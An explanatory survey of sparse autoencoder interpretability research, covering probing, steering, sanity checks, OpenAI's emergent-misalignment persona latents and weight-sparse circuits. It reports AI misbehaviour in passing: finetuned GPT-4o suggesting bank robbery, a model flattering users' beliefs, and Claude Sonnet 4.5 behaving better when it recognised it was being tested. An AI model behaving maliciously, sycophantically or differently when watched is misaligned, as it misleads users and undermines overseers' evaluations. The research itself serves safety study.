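Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a safety problem in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompts that ask a chat model for help with something harmful. Two members of the team also worked on the 113-dataset study, so the two results are not fully independent.

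The training set had 4,046 prompts. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set had 3,850 prompts from different sources, combined with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen. Both sets included harmless requests containing harmful-looking text, so a probe could not succeed just by spotting alarming words.

The dense probe scored 1.0 on validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution (OOD). The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents could fit it and were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe OOD. The team had expected dense probes to do better on familiar data but thought sparse SAE probes might do better OOD.

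The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions to see whether the SAE had lost information. OOD AUROC was 0.048 lower than with the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the team finetuned the SAE on chat data. On familiar test prompts, the drop was below 0.003. On OOD prompts, a probe trained on the reconstructions would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 4 or 5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a probe trained on the original activations. At least part of the problem therefore came from information the SAE discarded, not from the small number of latents.

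The team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research for the time being. It based this on its own test and other evidence, including other groups' failures in using SAEs to probe models, steer them and remove knowledge from them, and flaws such as feature absorption. It thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. But it said that SAEs were not useless, that some further work on them was worthwhile, and that it would keep using them, especially to explore puzzling model behaviour.

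### Replies to the probing results

In the LessWrong discussion of DeepMind's results, Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing test was weak evidence about SAEs in particular. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a classifier restricted to a few human concepts might generalise no better than a dense probe. Marks thought the result counted against interpretability in general, in a setting where there had never been much reason to expect it to help. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap was still bad for SAEs, whether they had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such concept. The reconstruction test supports the team's view, because the loss in that test came from the SAE itself.

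Another commenter argued that labels give the probe an unfair advantage, because a model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the one the labels define. An SAE that found the model's version would then lose to a probe trained on the human version, even though the SAE's version might be more useful for understanding the model. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs could predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, which neither of the 2025 probing studies did.

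Marks saw more promise in problems where there are no labelled data to train a probe. Marks and colleagues had earlier removed gender bias from a profession classifier by picking out gender-related latents, without any examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words also turned out to work well, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed.

### Finding faults in datasets and exploring text

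Both probing studies found that SAEs could expose faults in data. While preparing its prompts, DeepMind's team noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless examples very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before training its final probes, so the data problem found with the SAE was also corrected for the dense probe that later outperformed the SAE.

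Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Many of the mismatched labels looked wrong. In a sample of 1,000, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also revealed labelling errors, so finding them did not require an SAE. On the mislabelled sentences, though, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

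In another dataset, an SAE latent for punctuation showed that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. The researchers could also find this by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most. The SAE's practical advantage was that its latents already had descriptions.

SAEs may be better suited to exploring text without a question in mind, because nobody has to choose the labels in advance. In December 2025, Jiang, Sun and colleagues, in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used latents to summarise the contents of documents. They compared sets of documents by which latents activated in each, and found larger differences than a language model did given the same task, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. For example, they found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than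 nine other leading models. Using SAEs to read data in this way does not require the latents to be the units that the model computes with.

### Steering

SAEs also did badly in an early comparison of steering methods. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, measures how well a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency ($f$), following the instruction ($i$) and including the concept ($c$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

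$$\frac{3}{1/f + 1/i + 1/c}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one that leaves out the concept scores 0 whatever its other ratings. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines, including steering with the difference between average activations on text with and without the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than SAEs, and better than LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning.

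Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels explain much of the SAEs' low score. The benchmark had relied on existing automatic descriptions of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the topic tags users put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. On several forums, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score, but prompting still scored higher.

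Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so their result shows that some latents steer well but doesn't show that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever concept a user wants. They describe SAE steering as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

### SAEs on random models

A sound measure of SAE quality should give poor scores when there is little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. They first released the paper in January 2025 and published it at a major machine-learning conference in 2026.

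They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions, including some with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. As a control, they also fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same token appeared again.

To score each latent, one language model wrote a description of it, and a model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap was wider in smaller models. Reconstruction scores for the trained and random versions were also often similar.

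Latents in the random models typically responded to one token or a handful, whereas latents in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A random network can still carry enough information about its input to produce a latent that activates on only one word, and such a latent is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores of this kind fail to show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

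OpenAI's explainability measure may share this weakness because its token patterns suit single-word latents particularly well, but Heap and colleagues did not test it.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. They cite OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as one of the successes in scaling SAEs to frontier models, but question whether the usual scores show that SAEs have found meaningful features.

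They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Explaining 71% of the variance corresponds to an error of 0.29 on OpenAI's scale, about what OpenAI's scaling law predicts for a GPT-4 SAE with 16.8 million latents and 32 active. The two settings are too different to infer how many features that SAE would find, but the test shows that an SAE can reach this error while missing most of the features.

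For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one part held at or near its random starting values. The frozen decoder could not change the directions its latents write. The soft-frozen decoder could move each direction only while its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The frozen encoder could not change the directions its latents detect. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents:

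| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Probe accuracy, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Probe accuracy, five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| Editing facts | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

The last row measures whether editing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automatic descriptions of latents, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

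Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong as a general statement. No single baseline came close on every measure, and the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at one-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a different direction learned in training, which may be enough to pick up much of a real feature. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the one-latent probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Those scores are still uncomfortably high for SAEs whose directions could hardly move.

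The one-latent result bears most directly on OpenAI's probe measure, which also searches all the latents for the best detector of each concept. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, and OpenAI's largest SAE had 16 million. Chance cannot fully explain OpenAI's result, because the score improved during training while the number of latents stayed the same. A random baseline would have shown how much of the score came from having so many latents. TopK recovered artificial features better, but this did not help it on real activations, where its frozen versions remained competitive.

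### Whether the benchmarks can rank SAEs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, who had led the work on feature absorption, examined SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked scores as SAEs trained, and checked the scores against artificial data with 16,384 known features.

Two of the tests failed badly. One checks whether removing the latents tied to a concept damages a probe for that concept more than probes for related ones. The other checks whether removing the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, makes the classifier less biased. In some settings, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained. At its standard setting, the bias test also scored a perfect SAE, built from the known features, lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends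 against using either test.

The most reliable practical test was a version of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. With five latents, a difference of 0.008 between two single runs was large enough to trust. For SAEBench's older one-latent test, which uses only five datasets, the threshold was 0.035. The gap of 0.029 between the fully trained and frozen-decoder SAEs in the table above is below this threshold, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise. Some of the apparent ties between trained and random SAEs may therefore be differences too small for the test to detect.

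Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs, three times each, to see which measures could distinguish them. Only 7 of 34 clearly could. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from the 113-dataset probing test, and one was a score for editing facts. When the SAEs were very different, the measures gave broadly similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the similar SAEs, the correlation was 0.08, so a researcher comparing small design changes could get a different winner from each test.

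## OpenAI since mid-2025: SAEs for debugging and weight-sparse models

While DeepMind's team was cutting back its SAE research, OpenAI kept using SAEs to find out why models misbehave. In November 2025, an OpenAI group led by Leo Gao, the first author of the 2024 SAE paper, also published a different approach, training a language model to be easier to interpret from the start.

### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o

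In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that finetuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on bad advice in any of eight subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

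To see what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They followed OpenAI's 2024 recipe, with 64 active latents per token, but used stretches of 1,024 tokens instead of 64. Their search for the latents behind the behaviour had four steps:

1. Run 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after finetuning, and record each latent's average activation.
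2. Keep the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of them, and have another model grade the answers for malice.
4. Take the 40 latents with the strongest effect, tune the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the best 10.

The latent with the largest effect activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play such a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned versions. Several of the other nine latents activate on sarcasm.

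The toxic persona latent also worked as an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. However, some models finetuned on human-written data gave a mixture of incoherent and misaligned answers without the latent being very active.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they already knew about the bad behaviour and could test for it. When they ranked latents using only the finetuning data, the toxic persona latent came 58th. An auditor reading down the list would probably have reached it, but would still have needed a way to tell that it mattered.

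OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the latents whose activation had fallen. Steering with the latent that fell most brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with almost no loss of coherence. This latent is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which suggests that training on bad advice both weakens the model's usual helpful character and strengthens a toxic one.

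### Latent attribution

The latents that change most during finetuning may not cause the behaviour, and the method requires two closely related models to compare. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tried to find the latents responsible within a single model.

They define a latent's effect on an answer as the rise in the model's loss on that answer when they replace the activation's component along the latent's direction with its average value. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each latent, which is too expensive with 2 million of them. They therefore use a first-order approximation:

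$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation, $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Suppose the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit moved along a direction, and the activation lies 3 units further along it than average. Removing that excess should raise the loss by about 0.6. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant over those 3 units.

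To isolate one behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtracted the second answer's attribution from the first's. They used 35 pairs from a model finetuned on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution had a larger average effect than the top 100 by change in activation, and more of them could steer the behaviour.

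The same latent came first in both lists. It activates on heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model's writing provocative and aggressive. It also had the strongest steering effect in both cases, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

The formula uses only the SAE's decoder directions and ignores whether the encoder activated the latent. The SAE acts as a list of 2 million candidate directions, so missed activations, such as those caused by feature absorption, should matter less than they do for a classifier.

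Neither study shows that an SAE was necessary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two ways of choosing SAE latents but tested no method that works without an SAE. Wang and colleagues report that they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods, but give no side-by-side results. They also cite Soligo and colleagues (2025), who took the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers and found a single direction that could induce or reduce misalignment, much as the toxic persona latent does. The SAE's contribution was to split the change into several directions with readable descriptions, before anyone had guessed that personas were involved. Repairing the model required no interpretability, since about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

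### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object to building circuits from SAE latents and similar units. Such circuits look simple because the units hide complicated computations that nobody fully understands. A circuit may therefore reflect the choice of units as well as the model's real mechanism. Even with these computations hidden, some earlier circuits built from SAE latents had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

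OpenAI's researchers instead tried to make the model itself simpler. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. Each model started dense. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually lowered the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Zeroed weights still received updates, so they could become nonzero again. The researchers also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing one nonzero entry in four.

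With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many neurons uses up connections, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

To test this, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must decide whether to follow a variable with `.add` or `+=`, which depends on whether the code defined it as a set or a string. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. They pruned the model by learning which nodes to keep and fixing every other node at its average value over the training data (mean ablation). At the same pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models. Removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance.

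### How one circuit closes a quotation

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for matching quotes with 12 nodes and 9 connections. It uses an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens. The head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token to determine where to copy a "value" from.

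- In the first layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, so it detects quotes. Another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones, so it records the type.
- In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. At the end of the string it therefore looks back to the opening quote and copies its type.
- The copied value makes the matching closing quote more likely.

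This circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between the four main components and the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

A second circuit, which closes nested lists, measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than circuit size because the researchers learned something new from the circuit about how the full model behaves.

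### Costs and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Many of their neurons die during training, a problem SAEs also have, and some nodes in circuits for harder tasks still represent several concepts. Gao and colleagues think a much wider model, closer to the millions of latents in a typical SAE, might separate these concepts. They do not expect sparse networks ever to become as efficient as dense ones, so they rule out using the method to train an interpretable frontier model. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed compute and the difficulty of going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as the method's main limits.

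One way to avoid the extra compute is to connect a small sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues did this with "bridges" placed before each attention layer and each MLP layer (a block of ordinary neurons). Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activation into the sparse model's, and a decoder that turns it back. They trained the bridges to translate accurately in both directions. They also trained the sparse model so that a run that starts in one model and finishes in the other predicts the same text as the dense model.

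OpenAI researchers bridged a 4-layer sparse model to a 4-layer dense one, changed the activation that encoded the quote type in the sparse model, and passed the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to produce the other type of quote. A similar edit to the activation for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

Gao and colleagues note that each bridge is a kind of SAE. Its encoder keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values, and its latents are the sparse model's own activations. Unlike ordinary SAE latents, these must be useful to a second model that performs the same task. But a version of the earlier question about SAEs remains, because the sparse model could match the dense model's predictions while computing them differently, and two successful edits are not enough to rule that out.

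OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes the work as a complement to analysing dense models after training. OpenAI did not present any of this as a replacement for SAEs.

### Are the pruned circuits faithful?

In 2026 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work on three English-language tasks and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. The researcher also found several signs that pruning can produce unfaithful circuits, meaning circuits that don't match the computation the full model performs.

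One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training would not have taught the model this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. For example, one responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

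Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also produce the correct pronoun by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the pruned circuits did this, and they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have used a different method.

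Part of the explanation may be a step in transformers that rescales activations to a standard size. After pruning removes most of the model's internal activity, this step magnifies whatever is left, so a weak signal can determine the answer. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

In an important departure from OpenAI's method, the replication set pruned nodes to zero instead of their average, because this gave smaller circuits. Its author later suspected that averages might have been more faithful, and stressed that the problem was the pruning, not sparse training. In a reply, a researcher working on a related method reported similar problems and recommended removing random or deliberately difficult sets of nodes so that errors could not cancel out.

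Gao and colleagues had already written that mean ablation was an imperfect test and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing. That method swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks that the behaviour stays the same. The replication casts most doubt on the 16-fold figure, which comes from counting connections in circuits that an algorithm pruned. The quote and bracket circuits are better supported because the researchers also checked them by hand, and the bracket circuit correctly predicted the full model's mistakes.

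### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero, without pruning the model, and recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the best rule was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

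They scored a rule $f$ by restoring the weight only where the rule applied:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0}$$

$\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule also has to apply to no more than half of the text. These are the shares of nonzero weights that had such a rule:

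| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In its abstract for a 2026 workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These ranges match the looser column.

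The fairest comparison is between the replication's two models, which share an architecture and training text. The sparse model had about six times as many reliably interpretable weights, which supports sparse training without relying on the disputed pruning method. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed the stricter test. Some may have failed because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what it computes.

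### The ambitious and the pragmatic case

In December 2025 Leo Gao argued, as a personal view and not OpenAI's, that researchers should keep trying to understand neural networks completely. Gao compared testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing out values, which gives a little information at a time and can mislead. Full understanding, Gao argued, would be more like using a debugger, and would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may be scheming. It should also be more likely to carry over to future systems that work differently. Gao proposed building an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, then using what researchers learn from it to build one at the level of GPT-2.

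Around the same time, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that its team had moved away from that goal because it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The team now prefers to pick a concrete safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and judge a technique by whether it helps. It still values SAEs for exploration, but recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

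The team's main example is also relevant to OpenAI's debugging work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, partly because it could tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. OpenAI's two studies lack this kind of comparison, though Anthropic's researchers knew beforehand which concept they wanted to suppress.

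DeepMind's team saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough for frontier use, and Gao and colleagues say much the same about their own models. The two groups disagree about whether small, fully understood models are still worth studying. DeepMind's team wants research to be useful within about ten years and distrusts long projects without practical tests along the way. Gao thinks stricter measures of faithfulness can provide that feedback, but concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest ones. One critic replied that nobody could fully understand a capable model anyway, because it contains more detail than a person could hold in mind.

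### OpenAI's publications in 2026

The weight-sparse work has had more visible follow-up in 2026 than the SAE studies of December 2025. ICML 2026 accepted *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, whose abstract still describes scaling as a challenge, and outside researchers have built on the models that OpenAI released. In late November 2026, the front page of OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* featured neither approach. One of its two posts described LASER, which uses reasoning models and logistic classifiers, the same simple kind of model as many linear probes, to pick out useful data for safety evaluations. OpenAI may still be using SAEs internally without promoting them there.
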